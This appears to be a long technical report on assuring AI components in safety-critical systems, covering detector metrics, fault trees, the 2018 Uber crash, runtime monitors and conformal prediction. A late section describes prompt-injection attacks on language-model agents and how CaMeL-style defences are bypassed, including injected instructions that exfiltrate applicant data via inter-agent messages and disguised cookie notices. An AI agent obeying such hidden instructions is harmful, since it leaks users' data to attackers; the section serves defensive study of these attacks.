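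Raising the classifier's recall made the car stop more often for pedestrians, but also more often when no pedestrian was there. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, concludes that maximising recall for pedestrians may not make the whole system safer, depending on how the requirement treats needless stops. A detector that reports a person in every picture has perfect recall, but the truck would never move. The truck's engineers would have to decide how many false alarms the warehouse can accept before they choose a threshold.

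In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) adapt the confusion matrix to reflect what affects the car's decisions. They use a separate matrix for each 10 metres of distance. Instead of counting individual pedestrians, they record whether the detector reports any pedestrian at that distance, because the car stops for a group just as it does for one person. They tested this with YOLOv3, an older detector, on 85 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 detected 31 of 152 individual pedestrians, or 20 percent. It reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained at least one at that distance, or 27 percent.

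Even at the lowest top speed, the car had only about a 20 percent chance of meeting its requirement. This figure does not represent modern driving systems, because the detector used a single camera and was trained on data from another collection, and the analysis left out tracking, which combines detections over time. At low speeds, splitting the ordinary matrix by distance roughly doubled the estimated chance of success, so the choice of measure alone can change the estimate substantially.

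Both analyses treat every report as an independent draw from the matrix, as in the truck example with independent misses. This assumption can understate or overstate the risk. The truck collides only if all its pictures are wrong, so assuming independence may make it look too safe. The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable reports in a row to stop, so the same assumption may make it look too dangerous. If its first report persisted for the whole approach, the car would stop for 67 percent of pedestrians instead of 9 percent.

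### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers accordingly. The analysis replaces the camera and the network with probabilities estimated from 11,108 labelled images. A model checker calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees from it. The model represents the network only by its error rates, so the network's size doesn't affect the calculation. One calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

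The researchers also added a check for patterns inside the network that are associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. About 82 percent of images passed. The network classified the angle correctly for 76 percent of these, compared with 70 percent of all images. With the check, the aircraft was also less likely to leave its safe limits.

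Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the system would very rarely abort. Their published code allows ten attempts, and the chance that ten independent images all fail the check is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Their analysis assumes that images are independent and that there is no distribution shift. But a dirty lens would affect all ten images, so aborts could be far more common in practice. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future research.

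Limited data adds more uncertainty, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the whole system. They could do this for only four steps within a two-hour limit, and they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, in 629 images where the aircraft was far to the right of the line, the network never placed it to the left. By the 3/*n* rule, such an error could still occur in almost 0.5 percent of similar images.

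A successor, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), uses separate confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. In the part of each matrix that the paper prints, which covers four combinations of position and angle, TaxiNet was right on 91 percent of bright images and 39 percent of dark ones. An aircraft taxiing in the dark faces the higher error rate at every step, which a single matrix averaged over both conditions would hide.

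The same thing can happen to the truck. Suppose half its encounters take place in the aisles, where the detector misses 1 percent of pictures, and half in the loading bay, where it misses 9 percent. The average is still 5 percent. With three pictures and independent misses within each place, the truck would have 7.3 collisions a year, but engineers who used the average would predict 2.5. With six pictures, the risk would be 17 times the figure calculated from the average. Using a separate matrix for each condition corrects this error only for conditions that engineers have identified.

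### Fault trees and systems-theoretic analysis

The detector is only one part of the truck, so engineers often use a fault tree to estimate the risk for the whole truck. They put the accident at the top and use gates to connect it to the events that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one event is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. The product 0.05³ came from a small fault tree with an AND gate over three missed pictures.

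Suppose the controller loses the stop command in 1 encounter in 100,000 and the brakes fail in 2 in 100,000. If the detector's misses are independent, the total chance of a collision is about 15.5 in 100,000, and the detector accounts for 81 percent of it. Better brakes would therefore reduce the risk only slightly. A fault tree lets engineers compare repairs in this way and check the total against a target.

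Engineers can include a shared cause in a fault tree as an event of its own, which answers the common objection that fault trees assume independence. If dust covers the lens in 0.5 percent of encounters and hides everyone, it adds 0.005 to the chance of a collision, 40 times as much as the independent misses do. The harder problem is thinking of the dust in the first place and then estimating how often it occurs.

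Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises the deeper objection that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Her method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for circumstances that could lead to each harmful case.

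Suppose the truck stops for a worker, who then kneels beside the front wheel, below the camera's view, to pick up a dropped label. The detector correctly reports that nobody is in the picture. The controller releases the brake, as required, and the truck rolls into the worker. Every part has met its requirement, so a more accurate detector or more reliable brakes would not have prevented the accident. An analyst who asks when it is dangerous to release the brake has a good chance of finding this case. The engineers could then require the truck to stay where it is until the camera has shown the person moving away.

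A fault tree can include a faulty requirement as an event, but only once somebody has found the fault. Listing the ways each part can break doesn't naturally lead an analyst to cases where no part breaks. The National Academies describe hazard analysis in current practice largely in terms of the causes and consequences of system or component failures, and this focus makes such cases easy to overlook.

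STPA also has the advantage that engineers can use it without deciding whether an AI component's particular miss is a failure. That is often unclear, since nobody can state exactly what counts as a person in a picture. The analysis starts instead from the truck's movement towards a person. However, it gives no estimate of how often that will happen, so engineers can't tell from it which dangerous circumstances to deal with first, or whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. They can use STPA to find the ways an accident could happen, and fault trees for those whose frequency they can estimate. Where they have no sound estimate, it is usually better to remove the danger by changing the design than to invent a probability.

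### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then about 110 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road, would have stopped it in about 29 metres. If the system had been scored only on whether it detected an object, this would have counted as a success.

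The system never classified the pedestrian correctly or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that it changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that the system reset its tracking with each change, and so did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around her, treating her as a stationary obstacle. Its laser scanner then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the system abandoned the plan.

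By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system's design allowed. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car could only slow down gradually. It was still travelling at 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact, and another second passed before the system alerted the operator that a slowdown had begun. The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave this as the probable cause of the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

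For the truck, errors that change from picture to picture are fairly harmless, because getting one picture right is enough to trigger the brakes. In Uber's system such errors were harmful, because every change of classification erased evidence about the woman's movement. A consistent wrong label, such as "bicycle", would have preserved that evidence and might have led to earlier braking. A confusion matrix could have revealed this only if engineers had combined it with a model of how the tracker used the labels.

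The crash supports part of each side's case in the dispute over methods. The NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor and criticised Uber's handling of risks from the system's known limitations, which fits Leveson's emphasis on design and control. But the system also misclassified the woman and the operator did not watch the road, and both failures would fit naturally in a fault tree. Such a tree could easily have missed that, because the tracker was reset, uncertainty about how to classify her also left the system unable to predict her path.

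Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim about a single encounter. Uber also enabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing on public roads.

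## Can a simpler monitor or backup make the component acceptable?

Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, a separate system that might have stopped the car when Uber's software did not. Engineers often add a backup of this kind to an AI component, and make the backup much simpler so that they can check it thoroughly. They call this design runtime assurance, and one well-known form is the Simplex architecture.

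In each cycle, the AI component proposes an action, such as driving on at the present speed. A monitor, a separate part that checks the component's output or the system's state, calculates whether the system could still reach a safe state after taking that action. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have verified in advance, such as braking to a halt. Safety therefore depends mainly on the monitor and the fallback, while the AI component determines how well the system does its job when the fallback is not active.

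### The truck's switching condition

Suppose the engineers add a laser scanner to the truck to measure the free distance, which is the distance to the nearest object of any kind in the truck's path. The detector still looks for people, so that the truck can slow down early and give them plenty of room. Its report of "clear" is a proposal to drive on, which the monitor accepts only if the truck could still stop within the free distance afterwards.

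At speed *v*, the truck first covers a reaction distance *vt*, where *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and then a stopping distance *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is its deceleration. Say the delay is 0.3 seconds and the deceleration is 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle enough to keep the pallets in place. At 2 metres per second, the truck then needs 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres. The monitor repeats its check every tenth of a second, and the truck covers another 0.2 metres before the next one. It may therefore drive on only if

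free distance ≥ 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.8 metres.

If the engineers forgot the 0.2 metres a truck travels between checks, a truck with 2.65 metres free would pass one check and have only 2.45 metres left at the next, when it needs 2.6 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second the threshold is only 0.9 metres, so a slow truck can work much closer to racks and pallets.

The condition assumes that objects stay still and that the scanner can detect them. Someone who walks towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in the 2.4 seconds between the check and standstill, which raises the threshold to 6.4 metres. If someone steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the truck cannot stop in time. The engineers could deal with blind corners by making the monitor treat the edge of the scanner's view as an object, but the truck would then slow down before every corner, even when no one was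 there.

### A channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) calculated how far a simple second channel can reduce the risk of failure. A channel is a part that can bring the system to a safe state by itself. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might be able to claim that its design has no faults.

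Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if no demand will ever make it fail because of a fault in its design. Let *p*_A be the complex channel's probability of failure on demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system does not fail. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

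probability of system failure on demand ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Suppose the truck's detector fails to stop it in 1 encounter in 100, and the engineers estimate a 1 percent chance of a design fault in the scanner and its monitor. The bound is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Engineers cannot multiply two channels' failure rates to find how often both fail, because some demands are hard for both. For example, suppose 2 percent of encounters are difficult, and each of two detectors fails in half of those and in no others. Each detector then fails in 1 percent of all encounters. Even if they fail independently within the difficult group, both fail together in about 0.5 percent of all encounters, which is 50 times the product of their failure rates.

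The monitor either has a design fault or it doesn't, and this doesn't change from one encounter to the next, whether the person ahead is standing or kneeling. Knowing that it has one doesn't help predict whether the detector will fail this time, so the probability that the monitor has a fault can be multiplied by the probability that the detector fails.

With 20,000 encounters a year, a bound of 0.0001 allows an average of two collisions a year. That average combines a 99 percent probability of no collisions from this cause with a 1 percent probability of up to 200 a year. Buying more trucks wouldn't spread the risk, because every truck with the same monitor would have the same fault.

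The engineers also can't measure *p*_B by counting failures, so they have to judge it from evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the software meets that specification, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software. One failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the channel is perfect, and the engineers must then replace it.

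### When doubts about both channels go together

The multiplication is valid if the engineers know both probabilities. In practice they have only beliefs about these probabilities, and the beliefs may be linked. If the detector does badly in trials, an assessor may suspect that the team misunderstood the truck's requirements, and become less confident in the monitor too.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the team was careful, with both probabilities at 0.001, or careless, with both at 0.019. Each probability still averages 0.01, but their product averages 0.000181, almost twice the 0.0001 you get by multiplying the averages.

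Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a term *C* for the chance that a common fault defeats both channels, which gives a bound of about *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B, where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's estimates. For a well-built protection system, they suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *P*_A and 10⁻² for *P*_B, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that total is *C*, which better channels would not reduce. The truck's channels share their brakes, and both monitor only the area ahead, although the rear can swing out in a turn. If the engineers put the chance of some oversight of this sort at 0.1 percent, the truck's total rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011.

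Littlewood and Rushby also describe an alternative that makes no assumption about how the assessor's beliefs about *p*_A and *p*_B are linked. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent sure that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 percent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This bound is very low, but 15 percent is a lot of doubt for a safety decision. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues still treat the link as an open issue in a later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

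### What the guard must be able to see

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue generally for putting simple guards around AI, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Engineers of critical systems traditionally rely on a part only if they understand nearly everything it can do. They can't understand a trained network that well, so they should depend on it as little as possible and rely instead on simpler parts that limit its effects. The worked example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) follows this approach. It requires more assurance for the guards than for the AI sensor, and keeps machine learning out of the guards because machine learning might make their behaviour impossible to verify. But the example's monitoring subsystem still contains a sensor that uses machine learning.

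The usual objection is that a guard often needs the same learned perception it is supposed to protect against. The truck's scanner avoids this problem only because the truck can stop for any object. If the truck had to push through curtains of hanging plastic strips between two halls, the scanner could measure the distance to a curtain but could not distinguish it from a person in a long coat.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a mathematical study of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, gives the exact condition for a guard to be sound, meaning that it never accepts an unacceptable situation. The guard may accept an observation only if every situation that could produce that observation is acceptable. A person could produce the same reading as a curtain, so a sound guard has to stop the truck at every curtain. To avoid those stops, the engineers need a sensor that distinguishes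 people from curtains, which probably means another trained classifier. The claim that the guard may be perfect would then no longer be credible, and a second learned model also brings back the problem of shared errors.

Even a guard without machine learning can respond only to what its sensor detects. If the scanner's beam sweeps 20 centimetres above the floor, it misses a worker who leans out of a rack with both feet outside the truck's path. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is like this and the detector misses half of those people. These misses add 0.0005 to the failure probability, five times the bound of 0.0001. The engineers could fit another scanner at chest height, or the warehouse could forbid people to climb the racks while trucks are running.

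The dependability argument is therefore strongest where engineers can define the danger using something a simple instrument measures, such as distance, speed or temperature, and weaker where the danger depends on what an object is or what a person intends. Some designs switch to the fallback when the AI component reports low confidence, but the switch then relies on the component's own estimate.

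### False stops

A guard can also act when there is no danger. The truck's monitor makes ten checks a second, or 576,000 in a 16-hour day. If it wrongly stops the truck once in 100,000 checks, the truck makes about six needless stops a day. Littlewood and Rushby include the losses from such stops in the total risk, and point out that these losses do not shrink when the guard is rarely needed.

Suppose one needless stop in 1,000 makes the truck shed its load. That would happen about twice in a year of 300 working days. The monitor would still be well worth having, because the detector alone would cause 200 collisions a year. But if the detector failed in only 1 encounter in 20,000, it would cause one collision a year without the monitor, and the engineers would have to compare that with two shed loads.

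False alarms can also lead people to weaken a monitor. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks that fed them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and a fault in the one in charge kept its correct commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could issue a low-fuel warning, but another computer blocked this warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had more sensor data than the separate unit. The investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning should always get through. Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking for a similar reason.

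In the A340 case, a monitor that checked for fuel in the tanks feeding the engines would have found the danger, whereas one that compared the control computer's commands with its specification would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend taking a monitor's requirements from the safety case for the whole system.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

*Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, a summary of Littlewood and Rushby's work, notes that their calculation assumes at least one guaranteed safe state. A reactor can shut down and a truck can stop, but an aircraft in flight has no such option. If a monitor switches off a faulty aircraft subsystem, such as a flight control, the aircraft loses that function, and another system has to take it over for the aircraft to stay safe. That fallback is a working controller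 and needs evidence of its own.

For other systems, whether a state is safe depends on the circumstances. The truck is normally safe when it stands still, but not if it blocks a fire exit or stops just past a corner where forklifts turn at speed. The engineers could give the monitor a map and rules for choosing where to stop, but that would make it more complex and harder to verify. If the probability they assign to the monitor being imperfect rose from 1 to 5 percent, the bound on the probability of system failure would rise fivefold.

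A better solution may be to keep the truck out of places where it can't safely stop. If the truck is 3 metres long, the monitor could let it enter a fire doorway only when the aisle beyond has at least 5.8 metres free, enough for the truck and its 2.8-metre threshold. The monitor would still need only one comparison at each door. But someone could step into the aisle after the truck had entered, so the engineers would also have to accept that the truck might occasionally block the exit.

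### Limits on what a language model may do

Engineers can restrict the actions that follow from a language model's text more easily than they can check the text itself, because no scanner can measure how close a sentence is to doing harm. Suppose a help-desk model can issue refunds only through a program that refuses any amount above £50. No single refund can then exceed £50, whatever a customer persuades the model to write. The engineers still have to limit the number of refunds per customer, because otherwise the model could issue a hundred of them.

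In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose grading permissions by the harm an action could do. An agent could read public data after a basic check. It would need the user's confirmation to change the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data, and stronger approval to send an email or transfer money. They warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. The proposal is sensible, but they do not test it.

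Engineers can also have a separate program do calculations instead of the model. In *INSIGHT* (2026), a magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Raymond Madachy describes what he calls "deterministic delegation". The language model turns a request into a set of inputs, lists its assumptions, and sends the inputs to a verified program that always gives the same result for the same inputs. The program returns the result with a link that lets the user check the inputs and run the calculation again.

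In one of Madachy's examples, a user asks how reliably a ship's power plant with three diesel generators will run for five days. The user doesn't say how often the generators fail, so the model assumes an average of 2,000 hours between failures. The program calculates that the chance of losing all three is about 0.0002. If the true average were 1,000 hours, the chance would be about 0.0014, seven times as high, and the program's arithmetic would be correct in both cases. The formula also assumes the generators fail independently, which would be wrong if all three ran on the same contaminated fuel.

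Delegating calculations to a deterministic program removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still misinterpret the request. The program's interface can reject a negative number of hours but cannot detect a wrong number that is plausible. Madachy's design also relies on written instructions telling the model not to do the calculations itself, which the model may not follow. Showing the user only numbers that come directly from the program would be a stronger safeguard. Madachy demonstrates the approach on examples but does not measure how often the model misreads a request.

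### Separating instructions from data

Language-model agents also read text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in such text and the agent follows it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts what such text can change. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

A privileged language model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a complete plan as a short program, for example to read the messages in a channel, find Bob's email address and send him the time of a meeting. A second, quarantined model extracts the address from the messages but has no tools. A conventional program called an interpreter carries out the plan. It labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against security policies before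 each tool call.

A hidden instruction in a message therefore cannot add a step to the plan, such as forwarding Bob's files. It can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. Only a policy on where addresses may come from would then stop the system from sending a message to the attacker.

The separation makes agents less capable. The privileged model has to plan for results it hasn't seen, so it needs to know in advance what form each tool's output will take. It can't properly plan a task such as "do what this email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models,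 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

These losses may be larger in practice, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the policies on halves CaMeL's task completion on a set of banking tasks. Other accounts differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67 percent on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, but their citation for that figure is to a different paper. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. That comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, and the researchers had an interest in the result. The loss evidently depends on the model, the tasks and the policies,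 so a team would have to measure it on its own work.

The benefit also varies between models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of runs with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. With CaMeL on each agent, the average attack success rate over all five models fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. A determined attacker could do better than a fixed set of attacks by changing the wording until something works, so the result for unprotected GPT-5.5 does not show that it is immune. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against added steps does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

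### Gaps between protected parts

Every attack that still succeeded passed from one protected agent to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie. One agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction to email it to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. It sent the data to both Julie and the attacker, even though each agent had kept to its own plan. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels stopped all the attacks in the test, but lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

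The interpreter that enforces the rules can also have faults. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a step that depends on secret data changes it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't label the variable if the program skips that step, even though the skip itself can reveal the secret. An attacker could use this to learn whether an account balance is above a certain amount, so the simple channel was not perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs of its security, and their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. A proof covers only the property stated in it, so it cannot rule out every harmful action.

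A guard for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen has the same perception problem as the truck's. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice that the agent must close. A quarantined vision model then reported what was on the screen. This design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the agent followed an approved branch to a malicious website. Checking the page's underlying code or asking another vision model makes such attacks harder, but the researchers designed attacks against both defences.

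Checking the whole plan before it runs can catch some faults that checks on single steps miss. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL uses a model checker to test a plan against rules such as "no computer may be isolated from the network without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can revise the plan. Because the check simplifies loops, it too can reject safe plans.

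All these limits depend on the barrier working as designed. In 2026, some isolation barriers that developers had assumed were in place during AI tests turned out to be misconfigured, so a team needs evidence that its barrier works. It can get some evidence by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the barrier before each test and whenever the configuration changes.

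## Can the system rely on the component's own estimate of its uncertainty?

Most classifiers and language models can report a confidence with each answer, and engineers can make the system call a person or switch to its fallback when that confidence is low. This is most tempting where a simple monitor can't detect the danger, as with the plastic-strip curtains that the truck's scanner can't distinguish from a person. Suppose the engineers add a classifier that reports "curtain" or "person" at each curtain, with a confidence between 0 and 1. If it reports "curtain" with high confidence, the truck pushes through at a crawl. Otherwise, the truck calls a worker to look.

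### Calibration

A component is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the pictures it labels "curtain" with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 percent should show only a curtain.

A raw score need not be calibrated, because a classifier can make good decisions with badly scaled scores. If the engineers squared every score from the truck's person detector and lowered the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the truck would brake for exactly the same pictures, but a score of 0.9 would become 0.81. Training can also push scores too close to 0 or 1. Even after a large network classifies all its training pictures correctly, it can improve its training result by making its scores more extreme, although it will still make mistakes on new pictures. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though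 they made fewer classification errors.

Its preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's outputs by a single number before they become probabilities. Engineers choose the number that best fits held-out data. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.81. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this doesn't affect accuracy, because the most probable answer stays the same. But the same number applies to every prediction, so it can't correct a classifier that is overconfident only about people who kneel.

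A calibrated confidence can also be useless. If 90 percent of the pictures show only a curtain, a classifier that always answers "curtain" with a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but never finds a person.

### The hand-over rule

Suppose a wrong "curtain" costs 1,000 units on average, counting injuries, and calling a worker costs 20, including the expected cost of the worker's own mistakes. If the answer is wrong with probability *p*, acting on it costs 1,000*p* on average. The truck should therefore act only if

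1,000 × *p* < 20, which means *p* < 0.02.

In general, the system should hand over when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of handing over divided by the cost of an error. If the classifier reports a confidence of 0.99 but is wrong 5 percent of the time, the truck pushes through at an expected cost of 50 when it could have called someone for 20.

The engineers therefore need good calibration above 0.98, where errors are rare and hard to count. To support an error rate below 0.02 with 95 percent confidence, they need 149 independent cases from that range without an error. A good overall calibration score can't replace this evidence. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If each group is a tenth wide, answers at 0.91 and 0.99 fall into the same group, although the truck should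 act on only the second.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such a threshold into a vehicle. In its example, a car follows another at a distance that depends on a learned estimate of the leading car's tyre grip. If the estimate is too low, the leading car can brake harder than expected. An "uncertainty supervisor" substitutes the worst-case grip when the chance of this error exceeds an acceptable limit. The limit can vary with the situation, since a slow collision does less harm. If an error at half speed meant a loss of 250 units for the truck, for instance, its threshold would rise to 0.08. The paper also cites a warning in the car safety standard ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements drop inappropriately.

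### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works even if the component's scores are badly calibrated. It produces a set of possible answers, and the engineers choose how often that set should contain the right one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the confidence that the component gave to the correct answer.
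3. Choose an acceptable error rate *a*, and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, put every answer whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

With 99 pictures and *a* = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If this score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a confidence of at least 0.3. If a new picture gets 0.85 for "curtain" and 0.15 for "person", the set contains only "curtain" and the truck proceeds. If it gets 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both answers and the truck calls a worker.

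The method requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of falling at or below the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds even if the model fits extremely poorly and *n* is small. But a poor model produces larger sets, which for the truck would mean more calls to the worker.

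However, the 90 percent is only an average over all cases. Suppose 9 of the 99 pictures show a person, and the classifier always gives "curtain" a confidence of 0.95, whether or not a person is there. The 90 curtain pictures each score 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05 and every set contains only "curtain". If new pictures have the same proportions, the sets contain the correct label 91 percent of the time, but the truck pushes into every person. The engineers could calibrate on pictures of people alone, but the result would still be an average over people who stand and people who kneel.

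The average also includes the cases that the truck hands over. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so if half the sets do, a 10 percent error rate overall could mean a 20 percent error rate among the pictures the truck acts on. That is ten times the limit from the hand-over rule. To stay within that limit, the engineers would have to set *a* to 0.01, which requires at least 99 held-out cases. An *a* of 0.001 requires at least 999.

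*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration data. About 6 percent of random sets of 99 pictures would give the truck a threshold with true coverage below 85 percent.

### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes up to four next steps, and a fifth option, "an option not listed here", is added. The model gives each option a confidence, KnowNo keeps the options that pass a calibrated threshold, and the robot asks for help if more than one remains. Because the robot's earlier actions affect what it meets later, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of steps. It used 400 calibration examples and a stricter threshold so that the guarantee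 would hold for 99 percent of possible calibration sets.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it had been told only in part. With a target of completing 75 percent of tasks, it completed 74 percent, compared with 38 percent without help. It asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. A method that treated the model's confidences as accurate, tuned to plan equally well, asked at 72 percent of steps.

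In kitchen trials with a target of 85 percent, the robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that people always answer correctly and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A later system, *CoFineLLM* (2025), trains the language model further to reduce requests for help. Its hardware tests, which included unfamiliar tasks and environments, provide some evidence of robustness, but the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to those unfamiliar conditions.

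### Uncertainty wrappers

Engineers can estimate a component's uncertainty from the conditions it is working in, instead of relying on the component's own estimate. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed uncertainty wrappers to do this. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) separates three sources of uncertainty: model fit (errors that remain under good conditions), input quality (problems such as darkness or a dirty lens), and scope compliance (whether the component is being used where its developers intended).

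A wrapper treats the component as a black box. It uses a decision tree to divide the intended scope into groups with similar conditions, such as "dark, clean lens", and calculates an upper bound on each group's error rate from held-out data. A separate model estimates the chance that the system is outside its scope, for example from its GPS position. Suppose the truck's classifier has a 1 percent error rate in the present light, and the truck has a 3 percent chance of being outside its scope. If the engineers count every answer outside the scope as wrong, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4 percent, and the truck should call a worker.

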